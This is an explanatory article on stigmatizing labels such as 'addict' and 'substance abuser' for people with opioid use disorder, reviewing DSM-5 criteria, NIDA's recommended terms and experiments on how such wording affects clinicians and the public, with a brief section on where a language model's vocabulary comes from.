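# Stigmatizing labels such as "addict" in clinical writing, and how language models should describe opioid use disorder

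## Opioid use disorder, stigma and the disputed words

Opioid use disorder (OUD) is the psychiatric diagnosis for a harmful pattern of using opioids, drugs that include heroin, fentanyl and prescription painkillers such as oxycodone. It is one of the substance use disorders (SUDs), a group of diagnoses that also covers alcohol and other drugs. Older, blunter names for people with OUD, such as "addict", "junkie" and "drug abuser", are still in daily use. US health agencies and medical societies now ask clinicians to write "person with opioid use disorder" or something similar instead.

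The request to avoid labels such as "addict" rests largely on the claim that they change how clinicians judge patients and how patients judge themselves. Researchers have tested this claim in experiments, searched medical records for the words and asked patients what they think of them. The same question now applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask them about drug use and clinicians use them to draft notes, and both uses require a term for the person being described.

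### The diagnosis

DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines opioid use disorder as "a problematic pattern of opioid use leading to clinically significant impairment or distress". The wording here is from a checklist in NEJM (2023), the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A diagnosis requires at least two of eleven criteria within the same twelve months. The disorder is mild with two or three criteria, moderate with four or five, and severe with six or more.

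*Opioid Use Disorder*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the criteria in plain language. Four concern control: taking more of the drug than intended, or for longer; wanting or trying to cut down without success; spending excessive time getting, using or recovering from opioids; and craving them. Three concern the rest of the person's life, and cover failing to meet responsibilities at work, home or school, continuing to use opioids despite trouble with other people, and withdrawing from social, work or leisure activities. Two concern risk, either using opioids in physically hazardous situations or continuing to use them despite knowing about a persistent physical or psychological problem. The remaining two are physical, tolerance and withdrawal. Tolerance means that the person needs markedly more of the drug for the same effect, or gets markedly less effect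 from the same amount. Withdrawal means becoming ill when the drug stops, or taking an opioid to prevent that illness.

The American Psychiatric Association's *DSM 5 Opioid Use Disorder Diagnostic Criteria* (2019) does not count tolerance or withdrawal toward a diagnosis in people who take opioids solely under appropriate medical supervision. This is because almost anyone who takes opioids regularly for long enough will develop both. This bodily adaptation, called physical dependence, can occur without any disorder.

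A hypothetical patient takes prescribed oxycodone after spinal surgery. In the first week he is simply using an opioid. Four months later the same dose relieves less of his pain, and when a pharmacy delay leaves him without tablets for two days, he sweats, cramps and cannot sleep. He is now physically dependent. Tolerance and withdrawal are two criteria, which would ordinarily mean mild OUD, but neither counts while he takes the drug solely under medical supervision. A year later he regularly takes more tablets than he meant to, well above the prescription, has tried and failed to cut down, craves the drug and keeps missing shifts at work. Those four criteria alone would amount to moderate OUD. Because he no longer takes the drug solely under supervision, his tolerance and withdrawal now count too, and the total of six makes the disorder severe. A careless writer could call him an addict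 at either of the last two stages, and a reader could not tell whether the word meant physical dependence or OUD.

"Dependence" on its own is little better because it is ambiguous. According to Elite Learning's *Rhode Island Physician Ebook Continuing Education*, a training course for doctors, the word means tolerance plus a withdrawal syndrome in pharmacology, but in psychiatry it has meant compulsive use, inability to cut down, preoccupation with the drug and a higher risk of relapse. A chart entry that reads "opioid dependent" could therefore describe the man at four months or a year later.

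Opioid use disorder can also go into remission, which a label like "addict" does not convey. A person who once met the full criteria is in early remission after meeting none of them, except possibly craving, for at least three months.

### Stigma

The dictionary meaning of stigma is a mark of disgrace, but by 2001 researchers were using the word for everything from stereotypes to social rejection, often without defining it. In *Conceptualizing Stigma*, the sociologists Link and Phelan (2001) apply the term when labeling, stereotyping, separation, status loss and discrimination occur together. For example, a hospital nurse might read "addict" in a patient's chart (labeling) and expect him to lie about pain (stereotyping). She might also think of him as a different sort of patient from the others on the ward (separation) and give his account less weight (status loss), and he might wait longer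 for pain relief (discrimination).

Link and Phelan add that the people doing the labeling must have the power to give the label consequences. A patient may think badly of a nurse, but the nurse controls the patient's access to medication. Link and Phelan chose the word "label" over "attribute" or "condition" because an attribute belongs to the person, whereas other people apply a label, and they may be wrong.

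Link and Phelan describe an early test, from 1987, of how a label connects a person to a stereotype, which is the step that matters most for wording. In this vignette experiment, participants read randomly assigned versions of a short case description that differed only in the label. Half of the descriptions called the person a former mental patient, and half a former back-pain patient. The researchers also asked participants how dangerous they thought mental patients were in general. Those beliefs predicted rejection of the person with the psychiatric label but played no part in reactions to the person with the back-pain label. The psychiatric label therefore led to rejection by linking the person to a belief the reader already held. If drug labels work the same way, a better word may keep a reader from applying such a belief to a particular patient, but it would not remove the belief.

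Public stigma is prejudice and discrimination by other people, including health workers. *Stigma* (Zwick, Appleseth and Arndt, 2020) cites a review of 28 studies from 2000 to 2011 in which health professionals typically held negative attitudes toward patients with substance use disorders and saw violence, manipulation and poor motivation as obstacles to care. This is evidence of stigma in clinics, but not that words caused it. Patients with self-stigma believe the stereotype about their own group, for example that they are weak or worthless, and may stop asking for help. The Maryland Department of Health's *Words Matter* also lists structural stigma, which operates through systems and institutions. Insurance rules that cover addiction treatment less fully than other medical care would be an example.

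Treatment for opioid use disorder is also stigmatized. The medications are methadone, buprenorphine and naltrexone. Naltrexone blocks the effects of opioids. Methadone and buprenorphine are opioids, which patients take in steady doses to hold off craving and withdrawal. Critics call this "trading one drug for another". Zwick and colleagues answer that a patient stabilized on methadone is no more addicted to it than a person with diabetes is to insulin. The analogy is loose, since methadone produces physical dependence and insulin does not. Their conclusion is still sound, because under the DSM-5 exception, physical dependence on a supervised medication does not count toward the diagnosis. However, taking the medication neither confirms nor rules out the diagnosis. Some patients on methadone are in remission, and others still use heroin and meet the criteria.

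### Person-first language and the "Words Matter" list

Person-first language names the person before the condition, as in "person with opioid use disorder". Identity-first language names the person by the condition, as in "addict" or "alcoholic". *There's a lot of people who love them, so why call 'em* (Sundaram, Sato and colleagues, 2025), an interview study at a Boston hospital, describes the purpose of person-first language as separating individuals from their disorder. Identity-first language is not always an insult, and many Deaf and autistic people prefer it. Person-first language does not guarantee respect either, since "a person with a drug habit" still uses the discouraged word "habit".

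The main US guidance for clinicians is NIDA's *Words Matter*, a handout from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, the lead federal agency for research on drug use. It pairs each discouraged term with replacements and a reason. The main entries are these:

| Discouraged | Suggested instead | NIDA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| addict, user, junkie, drug abuser | person with OUD, person with opioid addiction, patient | The person has a problem and is not the problem; avoids blame and punitive attitudes |
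| former addict, reformed addict | person in recovery, person who previously used drugs | As above |
| abuse | use (illicit drugs), misuse (prescription drugs) | Strong association with negative judgments and punishment |
| habit | substance use disorder, drug addiction | Wrongly implies a choice; can understate the seriousness of the disease |
| clean, dirty | testing negative or positive; in remission; person who uses drugs | May prompt punitive thoughts and lower patients' hope |
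| opioid substitution or replacement therapy | opioid agonist therapy, medication treatment for OUD | Medication does not merely swap one addiction for another |
| addicted baby | baby with neonatal opioid withdrawal | Newborns can have withdrawal, but addiction is a behavioral disorder |

Some of these reasons concern accuracy, and anyone can check them against the diagnosis. "Addicted baby" is an error, for example, because a newborn in withdrawal has not tried and failed to cut down. Other reasons are predictions about how readers will react, and NIDA's support for these is uneven. For its reason against "abuse", NIDA cites an experiment, one of several on that word with clinicians and the public. For its reasons against "addict", it cites a terminology guide from the National Council, an association of treatment providers. Such a guide can record a professional consensus, but it is not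 evidence that doctors treat patients worse after reading "addict".

The case against "clean" and "dirty" began similarly. In a 2015 medical editorial, which Boston University's *Language Can Help Reduce Stigma of Substance Use Disorders* summarizes, Richard Saitz, Sarah Wakeman and John Kelly objected to clinicians calling urine tests "dirty" and praising patients for staying "clean" when they meant that a test was negative. They called such language unprofessional and warned that it could weaken patients' hope of change. They presented this as an argument and hedged its main claims with "may".

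Some evidence about "abuse" also comes from ratings, cited by Zwick and colleagues, in which members of the public scored thousands of ordinary English words for emotional tone. "Abuse" scored level with "asphyxiation" and "HIV", and between "homicide" and "rape". But people who rate the word on its own are probably thinking of child abuse or domestic abuse. The ratings cannot show whether the same feeling carries over to "substance abuse", a phrase that has lost some of its force through decades of official use.

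NIDA's advice is less strict than its table suggests. It accepts "addiction" and discourages "addict". In *Words Matter*, NIDA also tells clinicians to let individuals choose how others describe them, and acknowledges that some of the discouraged words are common among people with SUDs. Some of the patients Sundaram and colleagues interviewed called themselves addicts but did not want their care team to use the word. Choosing a replacement is also partly a medical question. Stigma affects people who use opioids but have no disorder, as NIDA notes, and calling one of them a "person with opioid use disorder" would be a false diagnosis.

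### Official names that kept the old words

Until 2013, the psychiatric manual used the disputed words. DSM-IV had two diagnoses, opioid abuse and opioid dependence. DSM-5 merged them into one, opioid use disorder, with three grades of severity.

The older terms "abuse" and "dependence" remain in ICD-10-CM, the separate set of codes that US clinicians use to record diagnoses for billing. Mild OUD is coded as "opioid abuse, uncomplicated", and moderate or severe OUD as "opioid dependence, uncomplicated". The software can therefore attach the discouraged word "abuse" or the ambiguous word "dependence" to a doctor's note that uses neither.

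The National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) advises clinicians against the word "abuse" but has it in its own name, as does the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that funds treatment. The Society of Behavioral Medicine (2020) urged Congress to rename both, and proposed "National Institute on Drug Use Disorders" for NIDA. SAMHSA has asked Congress for permission to replace "Abuse" with "Use" in its title, and the White House requested an equivalent change for NIDA, according to *SAMHSA Eyes Budget Boost—and Cutting "Abuse" From Its Name* in the drug-policy magazine Filter.

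Neither change had happened by late 2026. NIDA's *Request for Information* (2026), issued in August, used the name National Institute on Drug Abuse. In September, HHS (2026), the US health department, still used the acronym SAMHSA when it announced $247.9 million in grants from the agency. SAMHSA has been more likely to lose its name by being abolished. The Trump administration wanted to fold it into a new Administration for a Healthy America, but Congress rejected the plan in 2025. The physician Jeremy Faust wrote in October 2026 that Congress would clearly reject it again (Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*).

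The advice on wording has lasted too. NIDA's handout dates from April 2021 and was still on its website in November 2025. CDC's *Stigma-Free Communication About Mental Health* (2024), which the agency reviewed on November 19, 2026, still lists "junkie" and "addict" as words to avoid and recommends person-first language in general. It also notes that some groups prefer to put the condition first, and advises writers to ask people in those groups what they prefer. CDC wrote the page for hospital leaders who talk to their own staff about mental health, so it confirms only the general rule, not NIDA's full list.

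### Where a language model's wording comes from

Training, instructions and the user's prompt all affect which terms a language model uses for people with opioid use disorder. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. In that text, "addict" appears in novels, news stories, recovery forums and older medical papers, while "person with opioid use disorder" appears mostly in recent clinical and public-health writing. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of preferred answers, which come from people or from other models that apply written principles. This can move its vocabulary toward official guidance even if nobody involved was thinking about drug use. A hospital or company that deploys the model can add standing instructions, such as a rule that notes must use DSM-5 terms. The user's wording also matters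 because the model generates its reply as a continuation of the prompt. A question about "my junkie brother" can make "junkie" more likely in the answer, unless the later training has a stronger opposite effect. A model's default output is what it writes with no instruction about terminology. Researchers cannot tell from a single default output which of these influences produced a given word, so they have to vary the instructions and the prompt and compare the results.

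## Experiments on clinicians and trainees

Researchers have studied clinicians and medical trainees in the same way, by changing the words they read and comparing their responses. These experiments test the main prediction behind NIDA's advice, that certain labels lead clinicians to blame patients or treat them worse. Most are vignette experiments, like the 1987 study of the label "former mental patient". One changes a single phrase, while another rewrites a whole medical note, so researchers can't attribute the note's effect to any one word.

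### "Substance abuser" or "having a substance use disorder"

Kelly and Westerhoff (2010), in *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?*, surveyed 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences (a 71% response rate). Their average age was 51, and 65% had a doctorate. Each read a paragraph about a Mr. Williams, who was having difficulty complying with court-ordered treatment for substance use. A random half read that he was "a substance abuser", and the other half that he had "a substance use disorder". The rest of the paragraph was identical.

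The clinicians then rated their agreement with statements that formed three scales. The "perpetrator-punishment" scale covered blame and punishment. *The real stigma of substance use disorders*, a summary by the Recovery Research Institute, whose researchers worked on the study, gives two examples: that he "could have avoided using alcohol and drugs", and that he should get some kind of jail sentence as a wake-up call. The "social threat" scale covered how dangerous he seemed, and the "victim-treatment" scale covered whether his problem was beyond his control and needed treatment.

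The two groups differed only on the perpetrator-punishment scale. Clinicians who read "substance abuser" agreed more strongly that Mr. Williams was personally to blame and that punishment was appropriate. They did not rate him as significantly more of a threat or less in need of treatment. The experiment supports NIDA's warning about punitive attitudes, but not the stronger claim that the label makes clinicians doubt that a patient needs treatment.

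The lack of a difference on the treatment scale is weak evidence that the label has no effect on views about treatment, because that scale was the least reliable. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items in a scale (1 is perfect), was 0.64, compared with 0.80 for punishment and 0.86 for social threat. Inconsistent answers add noise that can hide a small effect. The social threat scale was more reliable, so "abuser" probably had at most a small influence on how dangerous Mr. Williams seemed.

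Tomlin, Mitisheva and colleagues (2026), in *The value of person-first language in forensic mental health services*, rate the effects in this experiment and in a companion survey as small to medium. By convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average) and a medium one is about half. In the companion survey, 314 people, about half of them health workers, compared a "substance abuser" with someone "having a substance use disorder". The Recovery Research Institute calls most of the differences in that survey large, and infers that trained clinicians are less susceptible to the label than other people. The inference is weak because the two studies differed in method as well as in participants. The survey's participants saw both labels at once and had to choose between them, so they could guess that the study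 was about wording.

Later accounts have made the 2010 result sound stronger than it was, including one by Kelly himself. *Language, Substance Use Disorders, and Policy* (Kelly, Saitz and Wakeman, 2016) describes the participants as "more than 500 doctoral-level" clinicians, although about a third had no doctorate. It reports the difference in blame and punishment but omits the two scales that showed no difference. According to Recovery Research Institute, the International Society of Addiction Journal Editors relied in large part on the experiment and its companion survey when it cautioned authors against the term "abuse".

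Even this tightly controlled experiment changed two things at once. Replacing "substance abuser" with "having a substance use disorder" removed the word "abuse" and also put the person first instead of naming him by his condition. A third version, such as "a person who abuses substances", would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of the grammar.

None of the clinicians read the word "addict". "Abuser" may suggest guilt in a way that "addict" does not, because of its link with domestic and child abuse. *Biased labels* studied bias toward labels such as "addict" in 299 people in recovery and health professionals, but it measured automatic associations, not judgments about a patient.

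### A whole medical note

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broken Records* (2018) describes an experiment in which Anna Goddu and colleagues rewrote an entire note. The 413 participants were medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) at one urban academic medical center. They read about Mr. R, a hypothetical 28-year-old with sickle cell disease who comes to the emergency department in severe pain. In this inherited disease, misshapen red blood cells can block small blood vessels, and doctors often treat the pain with opioids. Mr. R has no OUD diagnosis, but patients like him often face a similar suspicion that they are after the drug.

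The two notes give the same medical information but differ in about twenty places. In the stigmatizing note, Mr. R insists that his pain is "still a 10"; in the neutral note, he still has 10/10 pain. He "refuses" his oxygen mask in the first and "is not tolerating" it in the second. The stigmatizing note also uses "narcotic" for "opioid" and includes extra details that make him look poor or unruly, such as his hanging out with friends outside a McDonald's and his girlfriend having her shoes on the bed. Goddu and colleagues took this language from real records at the same medical center.

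Readers of the stigmatizing note thought worse of Mr. R. They averaged 20.3 on an attitude scale from 7 to 35, where higher scores are more positive, while readers of the neutral note averaged 25.1. The gap is about a sixth of the scale's range and was similar for students and residents.

Only the residents, about 180 people, made treatment decisions. They first chose a drug and dose. Then they read a nurse's entry from an hour later and decided whether to repeat the dose, raise it, switch Mr. R to oral medication and send him home, or tell him it was too early for more opioids. The researchers combined both answers into a score from 2 to 7 for the intensity of pain treatment. Residents who had read the stigmatizing note averaged 4.7, and the others averaged 5.3. (These figures come from an October 2018 correction; the original abstract gave 5.56 and 6.22.) More intensive treatment is not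 always better, but undertreatment of pain is well documented in sickle cell disease.

Many readers noticed the tone. Only 45% of those who read the stigmatizing note thought its author felt neutral or positive toward Mr. R, compared with 88% of those who read the neutral note. But doctors who recognize that a note is hostile apparently can't be relied on to discount it. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, even participants who recognized the language as stigmatizing were more likely to treat his pain less aggressively.

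The experiment is good evidence that a hostile note can change a treatment decision, but much weaker evidence about any single word. Readers who sensed a negative attitude often pointed to the phrases "narcotic dependent" and "in our ED [emergency department] frequently". These phrases come closest to a label such as "addict", but they also look like facts. A resident might have lowered the dose out of contempt for Mr. R, or because the phrases read like a clinical warning. Goddu and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of the twenty differences. They also acknowledged that their note contained many examples of stigmatizing language, so it may have had a stronger effect than a typical note would.

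Researchers would need four notes to isolate the effect of "addict". Two would share a neutral text, except that one would call the patient "an addict" and the other "a person with opioid use disorder". The other two would make the same swap in a text full of doubt and blame. Comparing the notes within each pair would show the label's effect, and comparing that effect between pairs would show whether it depends on the rest of the note. The label might add little once a doctor has read that the patient "claims" to be in pain, or it might make the doctor more likely to believe the rest of the note.

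### Treatment choices for opioid withdrawal

Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, applied the method to a patient in opioid withdrawal. They randomly assigned 366 students from three Chicago-area medical schools to read a stigmatizing or a neutral version of the case and then answer two multiple-choice questions about treatment. The 191 students who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatments than those who read the neutral version. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to the care of people with OUD, but its result concerns stigmatizing language in general rather than "addict" or any other particular term.

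The p-value was 0.027. If the wording had no effect at all, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 27 of every 1,000 such experiments. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not give the size of the effect. For that, Sheth and colleagues report eta squared, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from the difference between the two groups:

η² = (variation between the groups) / (total variation) = 0.013

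The version of the case therefore accounted for about 1.3% of the variance in the students' treatment choices. The remaining 98.7% came from everything else that made one student answer differently from another, such as knowledge and guesswork. For two groups of nearly equal size, eta squared converts into a difference in standard deviations:

d = 2 × √(0.013 / 0.987) ≈ 0.23

The effect is small by the usual convention. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random reader of the neutral version would do better than a random reader of the stigmatizing version about 56% of the time (50% would mean no effect). A supervisor could not spot this difference in one student. It could still harm patients if it recurred across thousands of notes, although nobody has measured whether it does.

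A study needs about 300 readers for each version of a case to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small (0.23 standard deviations). Changing only "addict" would presumably have less effect than changing all the stigmatizing language in a case, so a study of that word alone would need more readers.

Teaching had a stronger statistical link with the students' choices than wording did. Students who reported more education about substance use disorders chose more effective treatments, and the amount of education accounted for 3.3% of the variance. Sheth and colleagues suggest that better education might reduce the effect of stigmatizing language, but the correlation does not establish this. They did not assign the teaching at random, so the students with more of it may have been more interested to begin with, and well-taught students might choose better after reading either version.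 More teaching was also not correlated with more positive attitudes toward patients.

### From choices on paper to patients

Vignette studies are cheap and easy to repeat, and researchers have since given the vignettes to language models too. But every outcome so far is an answer on a questionnaire. A resident who chooses a lower dose for Mr. R isn't treating a real patient, and no nurse is there to object. In a real emergency department, a label might matter less because the doctor can examine the patient and talk to him, or more because the doctor is in a hurry and finds the same label in ten earlier notes. Research on person-first language in general has the same limitation. Schumann and Zohny (2024), in *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?*, point out that evidence of its benefits is limited to perceptions, attitudes and intended behavior, and that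 some studies found no effect.

*Clinician Stigma Toward People With Substance Use Disorder is Common* (Rastegar, 2026) summarizes a survey in which clinicians with lower stigma scores were more likely to provide medications for opioid use disorder and to refer patients for treatment. Rastegar thinks the link probably runs in both directions. Stigma may keep a doctor from prescribing buprenorphine, and a doctor who never prescribes it sees fewer patients recover, which may reinforce the stigma. A change of a few points on an attitude scale might therefore increase prescribing or have no effect on it.

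There is little direct evidence from hospitals. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* compared records with and without stigmatizing language across 221 hospital encounters. It found no significant difference in how often doctors started medication, in discharges against medical advice, in cost or in readmission within 30 days. This is a reason not to treat the vignette results as facts about care. But the study was small and covered one hospital with a strong addiction service. Most of the stigmatizing language in its records was some form of "substance abuse", which is much milder than the note about Mr. R. The wording was also not assigned at random, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

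*Deadly Stigma* (Singh, 2026) found signs of serious harm, though it studied obesity rather than addiction. It compared hospital patients just above and just below the obesity cutoff, where patients' actual health does not change. Those just above it received less diagnostic effort. The most stigmatizing providers also wrote notes about these patients that contained more moral judgment and doubt, and they accounted for the study's finding on deaths. Because the same providers used this language and gave worse care, their words may have reflected their own attitudes without influencing anyone else's.

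### A campaign against the words

If labels affect clinicians, the obvious remedy is to tell clinicians to avoid them. Kennedy-Hendricks, McGinty and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Exposure to Visual Campaigns and Narrative Vignettes on Addiction Stigma*, tested this in a randomized trial with 1,842 US health professionals, including nurses, physicians and health aides. Their campaign, named "Words Matter" like NIDA's handout, included images of clinicians with patients, a list of terms to avoid and their replacements, and an invitation to sign a pledge.

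Some participants saw only the campaign, while others also read a story of about 165 words, told by a fictional patient, clinician or hospital administrator. In the patient's story, clinicians use words like "addict", and the patient feels that "all they could see was my addiction". A control group of 201 people saw neither the campaign nor a story. Everyone then answered questions about people with OUD, and the control and "Words Matter" groups also judged whether various terms were appropriate in clinical settings.

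The table shows the control group's answers and how much every other group's answers differed from them. The differences are in percentage points, except for warmth, which participants rated from 0 to 100.

| Answer | Control group | Campaign alone | With patient's story | With clinician's story | With administrator's story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Addict" is appropriate in clinical settings | 46.3% | about −5 | −23.1 | −16.4 | −20.4 |
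| Unwilling to have a person with OUD marry into the family | 70.6% | +0.3 | −16.8 | −10.2 | −6.6 |
| Unwilling to have a person with OUD as a neighbor | 44.8% | −0.6 | −12.2 | −6.2 | −8.0 |
| People with OUD are not to blame | 58.7% | −7.7 | −1.7 | −5.7 | +1.9 |
| Warmth toward people with OUD | 50.7 | −0.3 | +7.2 | about +1 | +5.6 |

(The figure of about −5 comes from subtracting the reported gaps between the groups.)

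The campaign alone had no significant effect on attitudes. When it included the patient's story, participants were less likely to reject a person with OUD as a relative by marriage and felt warmer toward people with the disorder. Both results remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, as did the gain in warmth from the administrator's story, but the result for neighbors did not.

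The stories changed participants' views about words more easily than their views about people. All three made participants much less likely to accept "addict", but the clinician's story produced no significant change in any attitude. A health worker can evidently learn that a word is unacceptable without changing how they feel about the patients it describes. No version significantly changed how many participants blamed people with OUD for their condition, although the term "substance abuser" had increased blame in Kelly and Westerhoff's experiment.

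The advice about words may not have caused the improvement in attitudes. Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues also tested a campaign called "Medication Treatment Works", which promoted medications for OUD and had no list of terms. Combined with a patient's story about recovering with medication, it reduced unwillingness to have a person with OUD marry into the family by 14.5 points and raised warmth by 6.4. These gains are close to those from "Words Matter", so the patient's story probably caused most of the improvement. The trial cannot confirm this, because no group read a story without a campaign.

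Participants answered immediately after reading, and those in the "Words Matter" groups could easily guess which answers the researchers wanted. That cannot fully explain the change in views about "addict", because people who saw the campaign alone had read the same list and their views changed by only about five points. But the trial did not follow participants over time or examine what they wrote in patients' records. Its closest measure of behavior was whether they were willing to sign the pledge to use nonstigmatizing language. In the control group, 73.6% were willing, and no version of the campaign significantly raised that share.

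Patients' stories may not reliably reduce stigma either. In *A randomized controlled trial of an intervention to reduce stigma*, Hooker, Crain and colleagues (2023) compared a 30-minute online training that included patients' stories with a control training among clinicians from 15 primary care clinics. After the trial, they wrote that researchers still needed to identify effective ways of reducing stigma among primary care clinicians.

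## Experiments on the public and the limits of person-first language

The opinions of neighbors, employers, jurors and voters, as well as clinicians, affect whether someone with opioid use disorder finds work, housing and treatment. The phrase "person with opioid use disorder" combines a name for the condition with a way of referring to the person, and researchers have mostly tested the two separately.

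### Naming the condition

*A US national randomized study to guide how best to reduce stigma* (Kelly, Greene and Abry, 2020) tested six names for the condition on a nationally representative sample of 3,635 US adults. Each participant read about Alex, whose growing opioid use had caused serious trouble at home and at work. Alex had entered a treatment program, where the staff used one of the six names to explain the drug use. The names ranged from "chronically relapsing brain disease", the most medical, to "problem". The researchers randomly varied the name and whether Alex was a man or a woman, but no version called Alex an addict.

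Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores on four of the five scales.

| Name for the condition | Blame | Optimism about recovery | Need for lifelong support | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronically relapsing brain disease | 4.13 | 3.70 | 4.79 | 2.75 |
| Brain disease | 4.27 | 3.75 | 4.62 | 2.74 |
| Disease | 4.44 | 3.74 | 4.73 | 2.71 |
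| Illness | 4.38 | 3.75 | 4.68 | 2.73 |
| Disorder | 4.37 | 3.75 | 4.60 | 2.69 |
| Problem | 4.49 | 3.87 | 4.53 | 2.62 |

"Chronically relapsing brain disease" produced the least blame and "problem" the most. But people who read "problem" were more confident that Alex would recover, and saw Alex as less dangerous, than those who read "chronically relapsing brain disease". "Disorder", the word in the official diagnosis, came in the middle on blame and did not make people significantly more optimistic than the brain-disease terms did. The names made no significant difference on the fifth scale, which measured how much distance people wanted from Alex.

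Attribution theory offers an explanation for this trade-off. According to the theory, people judge a misfortune partly by its cause and by how much control they think the person has over it. The Recovery Research Institute applies this to drug use, saying that "abuse" suggests willful misconduct while "disorder" suggests a medical problem. A reader who thinks a brain disease drives Alex's drug use has less reason to blame Alex for it, but also less reason to expect Alex to stop. One statement on the optimism scale was that Alex could control the opioid use by putting his or her mind to it. Agreeing with that is hopeful, but it is also a common reason for blaming people who don't stop.

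The differences between terms were small. The largest gap in blame was 0.37 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations, and the gap in optimism between the same two terms was about half that. Alex's sex had a larger effect than any of the terms on how much distance people wanted to keep. They wanted more distance from a man, but blamed a woman slightly more. Kelly and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and call the results exploratory.

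The blame scale also has a problem. After a statistical analysis of which answers went together, Kelly and colleagues kept only three statements: that Alex's addiction was definitely genetic, that it was very likely to be inherited, and that a chemical imbalance in the brain was its entire cause. Disagreement counted as blame. People who had just read that staff call the condition a brain disease would naturally agree more with statements about the brain, whether or not they blamed Alex less. The statement that Alex's condition was "his/her own fault" ended up in the danger scale, where "problem" had the lowest score. The experiment therefore shows that medical names strengthen belief in a biological cause. It is much weaker evidence that they reduce blame, because scoring the scale this way assumes that people who believe in a biological cause blame Alex less, which is the step attribution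 theory is supposed to explain.

Less blame would not necessarily bring acceptance. The sociologist Brea Perry found that Americans generally don't blame people for being addicted to prescription opioids, yet 76% of respondents did not want to work with such a person. *Q: Is Addiction a Brain Disease or a Moral Failing?* describes interviews with 63 patients and 20 addiction scientists, from which Rachel Hammer and colleagues concluded that a disease label can carry its own stigma. They thought calling someone weak-brained could marginalize that person as much as calling them weak-willed.

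Pessimism is also sometimes justified. Many people with OUD need treatment for years, and a relative who believes this may be less likely to press someone to stop methadone too early. A writer can say directly that the disorder often returns and that many people recover, so that readers don't have to infer the outlook from a single noun.

### Naming the person

*Abusing Addiction* (Ashford, Brown and Curtis, 2018) measured how quickly and accurately people connect a label with "good" or "bad". The study recruited 44 people online, most of them in recovery, and analyzed the scores of 37. Words appeared one at a time. In one round, participants had to press the space bar for any word that belonged with "substance abuser" or "bad", and do nothing for other words. Another round paired "substance abuser" with "good", and other rounds used "person with a substance use disorder" in the same way.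 Participants had well under a second to respond, which left little time to work out a polite answer. Someone who closely links two ideas should sort the words more accurately when both ideas call for the space bar.

The score for each round, called d-prime, compares correct presses with mistaken ones. Participants averaged 1.99 when "substance abuser" was paired with "bad" and 1.61 when "person with a substance use disorder" was paired with "bad". The difference of 0.38 equals 0.39 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is between a small and a medium effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average score for "substance abuser" would be higher than about 65% of the scores for "person with a substance use disorder". Because the sample was small, the true difference in scores could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.70.

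The person-first phrase was less negative, but participants still connected it more strongly with "bad" (1.61) than with "good" (1.16). They also read a short story that described a woman called Mary as either a "substance abuser" or having a "substance use disorder." The wording made no significant difference to how close they were willing to be to her, but each version had only about 15 readers, so only a very large effect would have shown up.

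The same team, Ashford, Brown and Curtis, then ran a larger study with 1,288 volunteers, which included the words "addict" and "opioid addict". Their paper, *Substance use, recovery, and linguistics*, again found stronger links with "bad" for the labels than for the person-first phrases. The reported scores give a d of about 0.32 for "addict", 0.27 for "substance abuser" and 0.19 for "opioid addict". The result for "substance abuser" is smaller than in the pilot, as often happens when researchers repeat a small study with more people. The person-first phrases weakened the link with "bad" without strengthening the link with "good".

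Responses to Mary in the larger study give less support to person-first language. People wanted more distance from her when she was described as an "opioid addict" or a "person with an opioid use disorder" than when the story did not mention drugs. The person-first version scored slightly worse than the "addict" version, but the difference was not significant. In a separate group, "addict" significantly increased the distance people wanted compared with the drug-free story, and "person with a substance use disorder" did not, but the two drug versions did not differ significantly. Ashford and colleagues think their sample was too small to distinguish the terms. Mary's college education, job and family in the story may also have weakened the label's effect.

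Other experiments did find differences in the attitudes people state openly. Recovery Research Institute describes one by Goodyear and colleagues, in which 2,605 people rated a hypothetical person addicted to opioids on responsibility, dangerousness, and the positive and negative feelings the person aroused. Ashford and colleagues reported that "opioid addict" drew more bias than "person with an opioid use disorder". An experiment by Baker and colleagues, which *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?* summarizes, compared "addicts" with "people with addiction". Participants felt less sympathy for "addicts", were less willing to help them and wanted to keep them at a greater distance. The effect on sympathy and helping was moderate to large (d = 0.61). Because both phrases refer to addiction, a milder or more medical word can't explain the result, which makes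 this the best evidence among these studies that putting the person first matters in itself.

Ashford and colleagues concluded that the field should look for terms with positive associations, because most of the recommended terms were only less negative. *Investigating Different Terms and Stigma Related to Opioid-Use Disorder* (2025) continues that search with a vignette experiment in Illinois that compares newer terms to identify the least stigmatizing.

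### "Addicted baby"

The phrase "addicted baby" is medically wrong. *Assessing Stigma Towards Substance Use in Pregnancy* (Schiff, Stoltman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it also turns people against the mother. In the study, 1,227 US adults read a story about a Ms. Smith, who took medication for OUD and used no other opioids throughout her pregnancy. Each version of the story called her newborn either an "addicted baby" or a "substance-exposed newborn", and said that she had previously used either injected heroin or prescription opioids.

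The term "addicted baby", compared with "substance-exposed newborn", had no overall effect on scales of stigma toward people treated for addiction, blame and punishment, or support for the mother. The researchers had expected it to make people more punitive. The only significant result on the three scales was a combined effect of wording and type of drug on support for the mother, which explained 0.4% of the variation in scores. Readers of "substance-exposed newborn" were slightly more supportive of the mother who had injected heroin than of the one who had used prescription opioids, although the researchers had predicted the reverse.

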